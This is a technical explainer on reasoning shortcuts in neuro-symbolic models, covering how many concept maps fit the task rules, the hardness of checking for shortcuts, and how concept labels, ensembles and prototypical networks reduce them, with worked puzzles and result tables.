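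Rock, paper, scissors has the same structure. Suppose the images show hand signs and the label is the winner's position, left or right. A network that classifies rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock still predicts every winner correctly, because each sign beats the same sign as before. Swapping only rock and paper would make some predictions wrong. Rotating the signs preserves the rule's output, so by the earlier argument the correct reading and its two rotations have the same label, reconstruction, entropy and contrastive losses. Giving the network the true sign for one image is enough to distinguish them.

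Several swaps made at once can also pass the test. On MNIST-EvenOdd, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino count 35 shortcuts, which agrees with the 36 maps derived earlier, since those include the intended one. Only one of the shortcuts is one-to-one, and it exchanges even and odd digits. Making only one of its five swaps would break a training sum, so the data set has the discrimination property even though it admits this shortcut.

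We have no simple condition that is both necessary and sufficient for ruling out these renamings. One idea is to connect all the symbols through shared constraints, since separate groups of symbols can be renamed independently. But the three symbols in the cycle are connected, and they can still be rotated without violating the constraints.

### How hard it is to check

A program can search for a second valid map, and anyone can quickly verify one it finds by testing each constraint. Nobody knows how to always give an equally short proof that a task has no shortcuts. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino prove that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is *coNP-complete*, meaning it is as hard as showing that a logical formula can't be satisfied.

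The hardness proof turns a formula into a concept task. Each variable gets two network outputs and two names, "true" and "false". The constraints allow the two outputs to take the two names in either order, so every one-to-one map encodes a choice of truth values. Further constraints always accept the intended map, and accept any other map only if its truth values satisfy the formula. The task therefore has a shortcut exactly when the formula has a solution.

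In this construction, the number of shortcuts equals the number of solutions, so counting shortcuts is #P-complete. This is the standard class for problems of counting solutions, which experts believe is even harder than finding one. Choosing the smallest set of concept values to fix, from a given list, is NP-hard.

These are worst-case results, and small tasks are easy. The program took about 0.3 seconds on each of four digit tasks, including MNIST-XOR. But the results explain why no fast formula can replace the search on all sets of rules, and why a quick test such as the discrimination property must miss some shortcuts.

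### Concepts of different types

To describe such shortcuts in general, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino collect all the renamings that turn every valid map into a valid one. For the three-symbol cycle, these are the three rotations, including the one that changes nothing. Their definition applies the same renaming to all positions, which makes sense for digits. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, points out that it doesn't fit four of the benchmarks they tested, because the concepts there have different types.

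In CLE4EVR, for example, each image shows two objects, each with a colour (two values in the default setting), a shape (three), a material (two) and a size (three). The rule requires the objects to match in colour, shape and material. No single list of names covers the values of all the attributes. The most direct workaround is to number each attribute's values from 0 and apply one renaming to the numbers.

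Xu tested this workaround on the 12 combinations of colour, shape and material that satisfy the rule. Colours use only the numbers 0 and 1, so a renaming can't move the number 2, and the shape listed third in the configuration file always keeps its name. Under the default order, the only renaming left swaps the two colours, the two materials, and cube with star all at once. It links the 12 combinations in six pairs. The other 60 of the 66 possible pairs, or 90.91%, appear unrelated by any symmetry. Reordering the shapes in the file doesn't change this percentage, but it does change which shape stays fixed, even though the rule treats all shapes alike.

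Xu therefore distinguishes three kinds of renaming:

- A *global* renaming is the same at every position.
- A *typed* renaming is the same for all positions of one type, such as both objects' colours. This is what a shared network can produce.
- A *componentwise* renaming is chosen separately for each position. It requires a separate network for each one.

Under typed or componentwise renamings, any of the 12 combinations can become any other, so 0% of pairs are unrelated. Xu's objection concerns the symmetry analysis. Xu doesn't claim that the shortcut counts published by Takemura, Inoue and Nishino are wrong, since their paper doesn't specify how they encoded the mixed types.

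Xu also proves that, for concepts with two values, renamings account for all the combinations that share a label exactly when a set of XOR equations defines those combinations. Two-bit parity is the model case, while driving rules are far from meeting this condition. In one benchmark, 812,250 combinations of 20 yes-or-no concepts lead to the action "stop" alone, and the only renaming that preserves them flips a concept called "follow", which has no effect on the outcome. Mistaking a pedestrian for a red light is not a renaming of this kind, so we can conclude little about such errors from the symmetry argument, and a label-free objective could in principle penalise some of them. However, Xu's renamings act only on the values within a concept. If the rules treat two concepts alike, such as "pedestrian" and "rider" as reasons to stop, exchanging their names also preserves every label, and the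 same argument applies.

### Which errors training makes

Xu then trained DPL-style models on the sum and on the product of two MNIST digits, with one shared network and ten random seeds per task. Each model's training set had 6,000 random pairs drawn from all digit combinations, without concept labels. Xu tested each model on 2,000 new pairs, 20 for each of the 100 combinations, and counted the pairs whose digits it misclassified while still predicting the correct label.

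| Task | Misread pairs with a correct label, out of 20,000 | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, shared network | 0 | – |
| Product, shared network | 94 | All at product 0 |
| Sum, separate networks | 1 | Sum 9 (2 and 7 read as 7 and 2) |
| Product, separate networks | 101 | All at product 0 |
| Product with 7 in the role of 0, shared network | 33 | All at label 7 |

The misread pairs that Xu calls shortcuts are individual errors by networks that read about 97% of the pairs correctly, and none of these networks learned a wrong concept map. When the data include all pairs, the products determine every digit for a shared network, since k × k identifies k.

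The product 0 stands out because of how the loss treats it. If p₁(0) and p₂(0) are the probabilities that the two images show a 0, the probability of the label 0 is

1 − (1 − p₁(0)) (1 − p₂(0))

Once the network is sure that one image is a 0, the probability it assigns to a product of 0 is close to 1 whatever it predicts for the other image, so training provides almost no signal about that other image. In 66 of the 94 cases, the network read the 0 correctly and mistook the other digit for a different non-zero digit. In 26 it read the other digit as a 0 too, and in the remaining two both digits were 0s and it misread one of them. When the product isn't 0, the network can misread the digits and still get the correct label only if it makes two errors that cancel out.

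Arithmetic alone therefore predicts where these errors fall. Xu checked this by simulating errors independently for each image, using each model's digit confusion rates, and 99.9% of the simulated errors with correct labels also fell at product 0. The simulation produced 6.2 such errors per seed, while the trained models made 9.4. Something in training adds about 50% more, and Xu's data don't show what it is.

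Two remedies had no effect. An entropy penalty on the unconstrained image left 95 errors, compared with 93 without it. Concept labels for a quarter of the pairs with product 0 left 101 errors, compared with 94 without them. Xu's explanation is that a shared network learns each digit from the 90% of its pairs in which the partner isn't 0, so it already reads the digits well and learns little more from the pairs with product 0.

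Xu also looked at twelve sums and products where a typed renaming can't relate all the digit pairs that fit. For the sum 2, for example, no shared renaming turns (1,1) into (0,2). The models made no label-preserving errors on these cases in 12,000 tests. Xu takes this as evidence that training selects only some of the ambiguities that symmetry allows. The result is less surprising because each of these labels is ambiguous only when considered alone. The labels of the other pairs determine every digit, so training has no alternative map to select.

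Whether a wrong reading becomes a shortcut depends on whether some other label corrects it. In MNIST-AddMul, the digit 2 appeared only next to a 0, and SL and LTN models trained on products never learned to predict it. The same gap in the loss that caused a few scattered errors in Xu's models became a true shortcut there, because no other pair corrected the 2. Under XOR, no pair corrects the swap either. Xu didn't train on XOR, but the symmetry of the starting weights means that training selects the swap as often as the correct reading.

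## A four-symbol puzzle: how many concept labels suffice

In two-bit parity, one labelled digit is enough to choose between the correct reading and the swap. Most tasks need more concept labels, and the number depends on the rules, which combinations occur in training and the design of the network.

### The concept-supervision loss

Concept supervision adds a loss for every concept that a person has annotated. If the annotator has given the true values g_i of the concepts in a set I for an input x, the extra loss is

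− Σ log p(c_i = g_i | x), summed over all i in I

The loss is 0 if the network assigns a probability of 100% to the true value of every annotated concept. An annotated concept adds 0.11 to the loss if its true value has a probability of 90%, and 4.6 if it has a probability of 1%. The annotator may label all or only some of an example's concepts, and may skip most examples.

In Proposition 5 of their 2023 study, Marconato and colleagues count the concept maps that minimise this loss. Let S be the set of concept combinations that carry labels. A map α is optimal exactly when

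α_i(g) = g_i, for every g in S and every i in I

This condition restricts α only on the labelled combinations, so a joint extractor can still do anything on the others. Concept labels alone therefore guarantee that α is the identity only if the training data contains every possible combination and the labels cover every concept in each one. With 21 yes-or-no concepts there are 2,097,152 combinations, although the rules exclude some of them.

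Task labels reduce this requirement, because the extractor must also get the label right on the combinations without concept labels. As before, S_y is the set of combinations with label y. If ν_y of them carry full concept labels, the number of optimal maps falls to

∏ |S_y|^(|S_y| − ν_y), over all labels y

and, if training also achieves perfect reconstruction, to

∏ (|S_y| − ν_y)!, over all labels y

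A combination needs no concept labels if it is the only one that fits its task label. In digit addition, this is true only of (0,0) and (9,9), so a joint extractor needs labels for the other 98 pairs. With reconstruction, one pair for each of the 19 sums can go unlabelled, so 81 pairs need labels.

### Labels for three-bit parity

Three-bit parity has four even and four odd combinations. Without concept labels, a joint extractor has the 65,536 optimal maps counted in the first section, or 576 with reconstruction. The table shows how these numbers fall as an annotator labels more combinations, half of them even and half odd.

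| Labelled combinations | Optimal maps, task labels only | Optimal maps, with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 576 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 36 |
| 4 | 256 | 4 |
| 6 | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

Without reconstruction, the annotator must label all eight combinations. Even if only 110 lacks labels, the extractor can still output 000, 011 or 101 for it. With reconstruction, six labelled combinations are enough if three are even and three are odd, because only one output of each parity is then left for the unlabelled combination. Labelling four even and two odd combinations would not be enough, since the extractor could still swap the two unlabelled odd ones.

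The annotator can also label fewer bits per combination. Two bits and the parity determine the third bit, so 16 single-bit labels are enough instead of 24. With reconstruction, eight are enough. For the even combinations, the annotator labels two bits of 000, the first bit of 011 and the second bit of 101. The first bit of 011 is 0. Among the even outputs, only 000 and 011 start with 0, and 000 is already assigned, so 011 must get the output 011. The same reasoning determines the output for 101, and 110 gets the remaining one. The odd combinations need four more labels.

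With a separate network for each bit, labelling two bits of a single example is enough. The task labels are consistent with only the identity and the three maps that flip exactly two bits. Labelling the first bit of 011 as 0 shows that the first network doesn't flip its bit. Labelling the second bit as 1 shows the same for the second network, and the third can't flip its bit alone without changing the parity. The table gives the count for other lengths.

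| Labels needed for parity | Two bits | Three bits | Ten bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint extractor (whole combinations) | 4 | 8 | 1,024 |
| Joint extractor with reconstruction (whole combinations) | 2 | 6 | 1,022 |
| Separate network for each bit (single bits) | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| One shared network (single bits) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The difference arises because each label covers more inputs in a shared network than in a joint extractor. A joint extractor treats 010 and 011 as separate cases, so labelling one has no effect on the other, and the number of labels needed grows with the number of combinations. A shared network classifies every 4 in the same way, so one labelled 4 covers all 19 digit pairs that contain a 4. It therefore needs at most one label per concept value, or ten for digits, however many digits each input contains. The rules usually reduce this number further, for example to two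 on MNIST-EvenOdd.

### Four symbols and two sums

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* presents a puzzle small enough to list every map from symbols to numbers in one table. A network must assign a different number from 0 to 3 to each of four kinds of symbol, A, B, C and D. The intended assignment is A = 0, B = 1, C = 2 and D = 3. The only training constraints are A + D = 3 and B + C = 3.

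Two pairs of names add up to 3, namely 0 with 3 and 1 with 2. Either pair can go to A and D, and the names within each pair can be swapped, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 valid maps.

| A | B | C | D | Fits the label A = 0 | Fits the label B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | No | No |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | No | No |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | No | No |
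| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | No | No |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No | No |

Any single label leaves two possible maps. For example, if A is labeled 0, then D must be 3, but B and C could be 1 and 2 in either order. A second label for B or C settles the order, while a label for D adds no information. Two well-chosen labels are therefore enough.

In their introduction, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino write that the label B = 1 reduces the 8 maps to 4, but the table and their own worked examples give 2. Four would be correct if symbols could share a name. There would then be 16 valid maps, and B = 1 would leave 4 of them, one for each way of naming A and D.

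### Bounds on the number of labels

Suppose the constraints allow the intended map and k shortcuts, all one-to-one, and there are r concept names. An annotator gives the true name of any symbol on request, and each request can depend on the earlier answers. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino prove in Theorem 2 that finding the intended map takes at least

⌈log_r(k + 1)⌉

labels, where the brackets mean rounding up. Each answer is one of r names, so q answers have at most r^q possible outcomes, and the k + 1 candidate maps each need a different outcome. In the puzzle, k is 7 and r is 4. One answer can separate at most 4 maps and two can separate 16, so the bound is 2, which the labels for A and B achieve.

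The theorem also gives an upper limit. Call a symbol *disputed* if the valid maps don't all give it the same name. Labeling every disputed symbol is always enough, which takes four labels in the puzzle. In fact, three are always enough, although according to the paper an unlucky sequence could need all four. If the maps are one-to-one, the disputed symbols share a fixed set of names, so once all but one have labels, the last gets the remaining name. This lowers the upper limit by one for every task with one-to-one maps.

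The number of labels needed can lie anywhere between the two bounds. For three-bit parity with reconstruction, taking the eight combinations as the symbols gives a lower bound of 4 and an upper bound of 8, while the count above gives 6. The lower bound describes the worst case for someone who doesn't know the intended map. If that map is the only one that assigns 0 to A, the single label A = 0 rules out every shortcut, however many there are.

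Uncertainty sampling is the method with a proven bound on the number of labels needed. A program lists all the valid maps, requests a label for the symbol with the most different names in the list, deletes the maps that contradict the answer, and repeats. This takes at most k labels and never more than the number of disputed symbols. In the puzzle, each of the four symbols starts with four possible names. After the answer A = 0, only B and C still have two possible names, so the program doesn't request a label for D.

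For random choice, the paper gives an approximate formula that it describes as empirical, (number of symbols / number of disputed symbols) × k log₂ k. In the puzzle this predicts about 20 labels, although there are only four symbols. Choosing at random without repeats takes 2.33 labels on average, because the second choice has a one-in-three chance of being the useless partner of the first.

### Finding and removing shortcuts by program

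Listing the maps by hand is impractical for larger tasks, so Takemura, Inoue and Nishino use answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver searches for all assignments that satisfy a set of rules. Their verification algorithm first checks that the intended map satisfies every constraint, and reports an error if it doesn't. It then excludes the intended map and runs the solver to look for any other valid one. If the solver finds none, the task has no shortcuts among the maps the algorithm considers. For the puzzle, the program contains a rule that rejects any map in which the numbers for A and D don't add up to 3, the same rule for B and C, and a rule that rejects the intended map, 0, 1, 2, 3.

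The repair algorithm takes one of the shortcuts found, picks a symbol that the shortcut names wrongly, constrains that symbol to its intended name, and runs the verification again. In the worked example, it finds the map 0, 2, 1, 3 and fixes B = 1. It then finds 3, 1, 2, 0 and fixes A = 0, and the next search finds no shortcuts. Each round removes at least the shortcut it found and never the intended map, so k rounds are enough. The algorithm doesn't search for the smallest set of symbols to fix, which is a hard problem in general, as the previous section explained.

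The experiments ran both algorithms on eight tasks from RSBench, a benchmark collection for reasoning shortcuts, and stopped counting at 10,000 maps. Two columns give the number of shortcuts, first when several outputs may share a name and then for one-to-one maps only. The last two columns give the number of constraints added when names may be shared. Random repair is a baseline that picks what to fix at random.

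| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts, shared names allowed | Shortcuts, one-to-one | Added by the repair algorithm | Added by random repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (simplified) | 8 | ≥ 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | ≥ 10,000 | 5,759 | Failed | 7.1, in 80% of runs |
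| BDD-OIA | 21 | ≥ 10,000 | ≥ 10,000 | 21 | Failed |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | ≥ 10,000 | ≥ 10,000 | Failed | Failed |

The results on the digit tasks match the hand counts. MNIST-EvenOdd needs two labels because its even and odd digits form separate groups, and MNIST-Half needs one because its three readings all differ on each of the digits 2, 3 and 4. On Kandinsky, a set of images of coloured shapes, and on the driving task BDD-OIA, the repair algorithm had to fix every output, so it saved no labels.

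As the paper describes it, the algorithm can't fail. Any shortcut it finds respects the names fixed so far, so every round fixes a new output, and nothing would be left to name after 8 rounds on CLE4EVR or 21 on SDD-OIA. Yet both still had shortcuts after 100 rounds, so the code used in the experiments probably differs from the published algorithm. The paper describes the SDD-OIA result as consistent with the hardness of minimal repair, but that hardness applies only to finding the smallest set of labels.

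The counts for the last four tasks also reveal little about real training sets. The paper uses two to eight handwritten example scenes per task instead of the images' annotations. Adding examples can only remove maps, so the counts are upper limits for the concepts modelled. For BDD-OIA, at least 10,000 maps fit the eight handwritten scenes, while the real training set has about 16,000 frames. The paper also cuts Kandinsky from 18 concepts to 8. The largest searches took only about half a second because the program stopped at 10,000 maps.

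### Choosing labels with an ensemble

In larger tasks, no list of the valid maps is available, so the choice of which symbols to label has to rely on the network's own uncertainty. In an ordinary neuro-symbolic model, that uncertainty is a poor guide. For example, a DPL model that has learned the map 3, 2, 1, 0 in the puzzle is certain but wrong about all four symbols, so its uncertainty gives no reason to label one before another.

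Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, train several concept extractors that all fit the labels but disagree about the concepts. They train the extractors one after another. Extractor number t maximises

log p_t(y | x) + γ₁ · KL( p_t(c | x) ‖ average of p₁, …, p_t ) + γ₂ · H( p_t(c | x) )

The first term rewards correct labels. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new extractor's concept distribution and the average of all extractors so far, which rewards the new extractor for predicting concepts differently. The third rewards uncertainty, measured by the entropy H. The weights are γ₁ and γ₂. The final model averages the extractors' concept distributions. This average stays certain about concepts that the constraints determine, because all accurate extractors must agree on them, and becomes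 uncertain about the others, where the extractors can disagree.

In the puzzle, an ensemble with one extractor for each valid map would give every symbol each of the four names with 25% probability. After the label A = 0, only two extractors would fit. The ensemble would then be certain about A and D and split evenly on B and C, so the next label would be for B or C, as with uncertainty sampling. A complete ensemble can require as many members as there are optimal maps, which would be 65,536 for three-bit parity with a joint extractor. But two members that disagree on every symbol, such as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1, 0, are enough to show that all four symbols are ambiguous. The experiments used five to ten members.

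The ensembles were much less overconfident on MNIST-Half. The expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.69 to 0.37 for DPL's concepts. An ordinary ensemble, whose members aren't trained to learn different concepts, only reduced it to 0.64. The calibration error for the labels rose from 0.02 to 0.09. Training time grows in proportion to the number of extractors.

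The authors then used the ensemble to choose concept labels on Kandinsky, where the task is to decide whether an image follows the same pattern as two others. They pretrained DPL on 10 examples of red squares, then requested labels for more objects, starting with those whose concepts were most uncertain. They compared three ways of choosing the objects.

| How the objects were chosen | Concept accuracy |
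|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the ensemble | Above 90% after 50 labels |
| Uncertainty of a single DPL model | Levels off at about 75% |
| At random | Levels off at about 75% |

The single model's uncertainty was no better than random choice, as the puzzle suggests it would be. Label accuracy was high with all three methods, so it could not have revealed the difference. The comparison favours the ensemble, but it covers only one data set of simple shapes.

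The two plateaus are harder to explain. Kandinsky objects come in nine kinds, from three shapes and three colours. If the kinds are about equally common, 50 random choices have only a 0.3% chance of missing any particular one. By the counting argument, one label per kind would be enough for a network that processes each object separately, so random choice should have solved the task long before the fiftieth label. The concept maps evidently omit something that limits training, such as differences between images of the same kind or a conflict between the label loss and the concept loss.

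### Concept labels over a sequence of tasks

Labels can also lose their effect. In continual learning, a network trains on a series of tasks without access to all the earlier data, so it tends to forget what it learned first. A network that learned the digit 4 from labelled images in the first task may read it differently after a second task that contains no 4s.

In their 2023 study of neuro-symbolic continual learning, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues combined concept labels with *concept rehearsal*. The model stores some earlier examples with the concepts it predicted for them, and training penalises it for changing those predictions. Rehearsing only the task labels would not be enough, because a network can move from one shortcut to another, changing its concepts while still predicting the old labels correctly.

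The four-symbol puzzle shows why rehearsal needs the labels. Suppose the first task contains only A and D, the second contains only B and C, and all names must differ. With the label A = 0 in the first task, rehearsal preserves A = 0 and D = 3, so the second task has to give B and C the names 1 and 2, and only their order remains open. Without the label, the network may finish the first task with A = 1 and D = 2. Rehearsal then preserves this error, and B and C have to take the names 0 and 3, which are wrong in either order. Marconato and colleagues note in their later study that the continual-learning work proposed combining rehearsal with concept labels without a theoretical justification. Proposition 5 partly justifies the combination by identifying which maps the labels exclude, but it doesn't cover forgetting.

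### Wrong labels, varied images and missing maps

The bounds assume that the annotator is always right. If one label in ten is wrong, a single label for two-bit parity selects the swap 10% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent labels reduces this to 2.8%, and five labels reduce it to 0.9%. In the puzzle, the labels for A and B are both correct only 81% of the time. If the annotator correctly labels B as 1 but mislabels A as 1 or 2, no valid one-to-one map fits both labels, so the error is detectable. But if the annotator mislabels A as 3, the map 3, 1, 2, 0 fits and the error goes unnoticed. A label for D would expose it, although the query bounds treat that label as wasted. Real annotations also contain systematic errors, which more labels of the same kind don't remove. In BDD-OIA, for example, the labels for many frames mark the concepts that justify a left turn as absent.

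The bounds also treat all images of a concept alike, so one labelled 4 is enough to fix how the network classifies every 4. But the proof of Proposition 5 assumes the lowest possible concept loss on all images of the labelled combinations. A flexible network may memorise a few labelled images and misclassify the rest, or fail to fit even those, as DPL did with the labelled 4s and 9s of MNIST-EvenOdd.

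Uncertainty sampling also has the problem that it needs the complete list of valid maps. One suggestion is to stop the solver after, say, 100 maps if there are too many. But a solver may list similar maps one after another. If it stopped after the first two rows of the puzzle's table, A and D would appear settled, and the program would request a label only for B and miss the shortcut 3, 1, 2, 0. Running the verification algorithm again with the new label catches this, because it needs to find only one remaining counterexample. An ensemble has no such check. If all its members share a shortcut, they agree on the wrong concept, so the method doesn't request a label for it.

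## One or a few labelled examples per concept: prototypes

An ordinary network can fit a concept label by memorising the labelled image and misclassifying all the others. A prototypical network makes this harder, because it classifies each new image by its distance to the labelled ones. Snell and colleagues introduced such networks in 2017 for learning classes from a few examples. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia combine prototypical networks with DPL, SL and LTN.

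### From labelled images to a classifier

The network f turns an image x into an embedding, a list of 64 numbers for handwritten digits. If S_c is the set of labelled images of concept c, the prototype of c is the average of their embeddings:

μ_c = (1 / |S_c|) Σ f(x), summed over all x in S_c

With a single labelled image, the prototype is that image's embedding. The network classifies a new image by its squared distance to each prototype:

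p(c | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − μ_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖f(x) − μ_c′‖²), with the sum over all concepts c′

Training minimizes the sum of two losses. The first penalizes errors the network makes when it classifies some of the labelled images from the prototypes of the rest. The second is the usual rule loss of DPL, SL or LTN on the images without concept labels. Because the prototypes are embeddings too, training recomputes them as the network changes.

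In this example with two-dimensional embeddings, the only digits are 4, 5 and 6. Two labelled 4s at (0, 0) and (2, 0) give the prototype (1, 0). The prototypes of 5 and 6 are (1, 2) and (3, 0). The training input is two images whose digits sum to 10, with embeddings (1, 0.5) and (2, 1).

| Digit | First image: squared distance | First image: probability | Second image: squared distance | Second image: probability | Second image, given the sum 10 |
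|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 87% | 2 | 33% | 2% |
| 5 | 2.25 | 12% | 2 | 33% | 12% |
| 6 | 4.25 | 2% | 2 | 33% | 87% |

The prototypes alone can't classify the second image. But the first image is probably a 4, so the sum makes the second one probably a 6. Andolfi and Giunchiglia derive how the rule loss moves an embedding. For DPL, their formula says that a training step moves it in the direction

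Σ q_c μ_c − Σ p_c μ_c

where p_c is the current probability of concept c and q_c is its probability given the label. Here the direction is (1.07, −0.43), which brings the second image closer to the prototype of 6 and takes it away from the other two.

Expanding the squared distance in this formula shows that the prototype classifier is an ordinary output layer with weights 2μ_c. The paper presents the formula as the difference from ordinary networks, whose rule loss takes no account of similarity to labelled images, but the difference is in where the weights come from. Each row of the prototype classifier's weights comes from an image with a known name, whereas an ordinary network's weights start at random, which is why a network trained on two-bit parity learns the swap as often as the correct reading.

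### What the guarantee assumes

The paper's Proposition 5.1 counts the concept maps that remain. It makes the same assumption about the images as the proposition on reconstruction and adds *separability*, which means that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype and different concepts have different closest prototypes. The closest prototype may have the wrong name. Under these assumptions, labelling one example per concept leaves as many optimal maps as labelling every occurrence of those concepts.

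On MNIST-EvenOdd, separability rules out every concept mapping except the identity and the even-odd exchange, without any labelled digits. One labelled digit is then enough to choose between the two.

With one labelled image for every digit, the rules aren't needed. The labelled 4 has a distance of 0 to the prototype of 4, so that prototype is the closest one for this image and, by separability, for every other 4. Assuming separability therefore amounts to assuming that the network reads every digit correctly. The proposition shows that a label can cover more images when the clusters are good, but whether training produces such clusters has to be tested in experiments.

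The assumption can fail if a concept has two appearances. Suppose 7s without a crossbar lie at (0, 0), 7s with a crossbar at (4, 0), and the prototype of 2 at (5, 0). If the only labelled 7 has no crossbar, every crossed 7 is closer to the 2. Labelling one 7 of each kind moves the prototype of 7 to (2, 0), but crossed 7s are still closer to the 2 (squared distance 1) than to the 7 (squared distance 4), so the network gives them a 5% probability of being a 7. More labels help only if training also moves the two kinds of 7 closer together.

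The rule loss can correct an example that lies closer to the wrong prototype, but only if the mistake changes the output. In MNIST-EvenOdd, 7 occurs only with 3, and reading the pair as 3 and 2 gives a sum of 5 instead of 10, so the loss penalizes the error. But if pedestrians at night lie closer to the prototype of a red light than to that of a pedestrian, the rule loss never corrects the error, because the car has to stop for both.

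If two concepts overlap, their prototypes nearly coincide. With prototypes at (0, 0) and (0.2, 0), an image exactly on the first one gets only a 51% probability for that concept. The choice between the two then depends almost entirely on the rules, as it does without labels.

### How many labels the experiments used

Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested the method on MNIST-EvenOdd, Kandinsky and the driving task BDD-OIA. The table compares the number of labels they used with the number that full concept supervision would need on the same training sets.

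| Task | Labelled for the prototypes | Full concept supervision |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 digits | 13,440 digits |
| Kandinsky | 9 objects | 36,000 objects |
| BDD-OIA | 126 frames, 2,646 concept values | 16,080 frames, 337,680 concept values |

The savings are large, but the table leaves out the work of finding the objects. The Kandinsky experiments first required training a detector to locate the shapes in each image. The BDD-OIA experiments used a detector already trained on annotated driving images.

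### Ten labelled digits

The next table gives concept F1 on MNIST-EvenOdd with the standard deviation over ten runs. The second row combines the entropy term with labels for every 4 and 9, about 3,360 digits. In the two pretraining rows, an ordinary network gets the same ten labelled images, plus more than 200 altered copies of each.

| Training | Labelled digits | DPL | SL | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
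| Sums only | 0 | 4 ± 5 | 4 ± 4 | 5 ± 4 |
| Entropy and concept labels | about 3,360 | 96 ± 6 | 31 ± 7 | 98 ± 0 |
| Pretraining once | 10 | 55 ± 28 | 42 ± 28 | 39 ± 25 |
| Pretraining again before each epoch | 10 | 81 ± 33 | 94 ± 12 | 19 ± 26 |
| Prototypes | 10 | 96 ± 4 | 98 ± 1 | 95 ± 3 |

Prototypes are the only remedy in the table that works with all three methods, and their results vary little between runs. They worked without altered copies, and adding some raised the scores by at most two points. Repeated pretraining does almost as well for SL but fails in some DPL runs and most LTN runs. The prototype models also use a different convolutional network from the baselines, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

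With prototypes, label accuracy was 98% for DPL, 97% for SL and 91% for LTN, compared with 87%, 99% and 61% when training on sums alone. SL's label F1 dropped much more than its accuracy, from 99 to 74. According to the paper, SL and LTN tolerate occasional misreadings, while DPL considers only digits that fit the sum. The F1 drop may be this large because the score is averaged over classes. The training pairs have only three sums, so if a misread digit produces a fourth, three scores near 98 and one of 0 average about 74.

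### A rerun and an extension in 2026

A rerun by other researchers did not reproduce the small spread. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, trained SL with prototypes on MNIST-EvenOdd with ten seeds and one labelled image per digit. Digit accuracy was 85.4% ± 17.2, compared with 98% ± 1 in the original paper. They attribute the spread to runs that fell into shortcuts. The result would be consistent with two of the ten runs misreading all the even or all the odd digits and the others reading 94% correctly, which gives about 85% ± 18.

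The rerun tested sums of one even and one odd digit, which expose such misreadings. Label accuracy was 73.8% ± 29.8, compared with 97% on the familiar pairs in the original. One labelled image per digit makes shortcuts less likely but does not rule them out, because a network can still place most 4s near the prototype of another digit.

The same researchers propose a variant, Soft-PNet, that keeps the prototypes and replaces the rule loss. For each training input, a program uses a precomputed list to find combinations of concepts that fit the label, then scores them with the prototype probabilities. It keeps the highest-scoring combinations and occasionally swaps one for another valid combination. The network then trains towards a weighted average of the kept combinations, except on MNIST-EvenOdd, where it trains towards the single best one. This is close to abductive learning, with the prototypes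 used to select the combinations. The table compares concept accuracy and label accuracy, in percent. Soft grounding is an older method of the same kind that scores the combinations with the network's own predictions and uses no labelled images.

| Task | Soft grounding: concept / label | SL with prototypes: concept / label | Soft-PNet: concept / label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 27.3 ± 11.5 / 5.1 ± 4.7 | 85.4 ± 17.2 / 73.8 ± 29.8 | 96.4 ± 6.3 / 93.0 ± 12.2 |
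| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 31.8 ± 16.0 / 75.8 ± 9.7 | 98.8 ± 0.3 / 91.2 ± 2.3 | 98.6 ± 0.6 / 89.8 ± 4.0 |
| Kandinsky | – | 91.5 ± 2.3 / 83.8 ± 3.7 | 90.3 ± 2.2 / 81.6 ± 7.4 |

In the Sudoku task, the model receives a filled grid and predicts whether it is valid. Any renaming of the four digits preserves validity, so a method without labelled digits should average about 25% digit accuracy, and soft grounding came close to that. Four labelled images raised digit accuracy to almost 99%. The remaining label errors follow from misread digits. The model must read all 16 digits of a valid grid correctly, which happens for about 80% of grids at a digit accuracy of 98.6%. Invalid grids nearly always stay invalid when digits are misread. With equal numbers of valid and invalid grids, the expected label accuracy is therefore 90%.

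Galván-López and colleagues also removed parts of Soft-PNet one at a time on Sudoku. Digit accuracy stayed at 98.5% without the step that swaps combinations, but fell to 73.0% when they kept only one combination. Removing the prototypes lowered it only to 90.0%. Sudoku's rules treat all digits alike, so a model can't reach that accuracy without some information about which digit is which. That version must therefore still have used the labelled digits, probably in the loss that trains the embeddings.

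Soft-PNet's main advantage outside MNIST-EvenOdd is convenience. It needs no new loss for each task, and on Sudoku an epoch took 21.5 seconds instead of 43.4. However, it needs a list of valid combinations, and for Kandinsky that list could only be a sample of them.

### Shapes and colours

A Kandinsky input has three images of three objects each, and the images must share a pattern, such as three different colours. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled one object of each of the nine kinds and trained one network for shapes and one for colours.

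| Training | DPL: label / concept F1 | SL: label / concept F1 | LTN: label / concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 33 / 25 | 33 / 20 | 34 / 22 |
| Pretraining on 9 objects | 80 / 91 | 76 / 90 | 74 / 90 |
| Prototypes from 9 objects | 99 / 94 | 88 / 92 | 78 / 90 |

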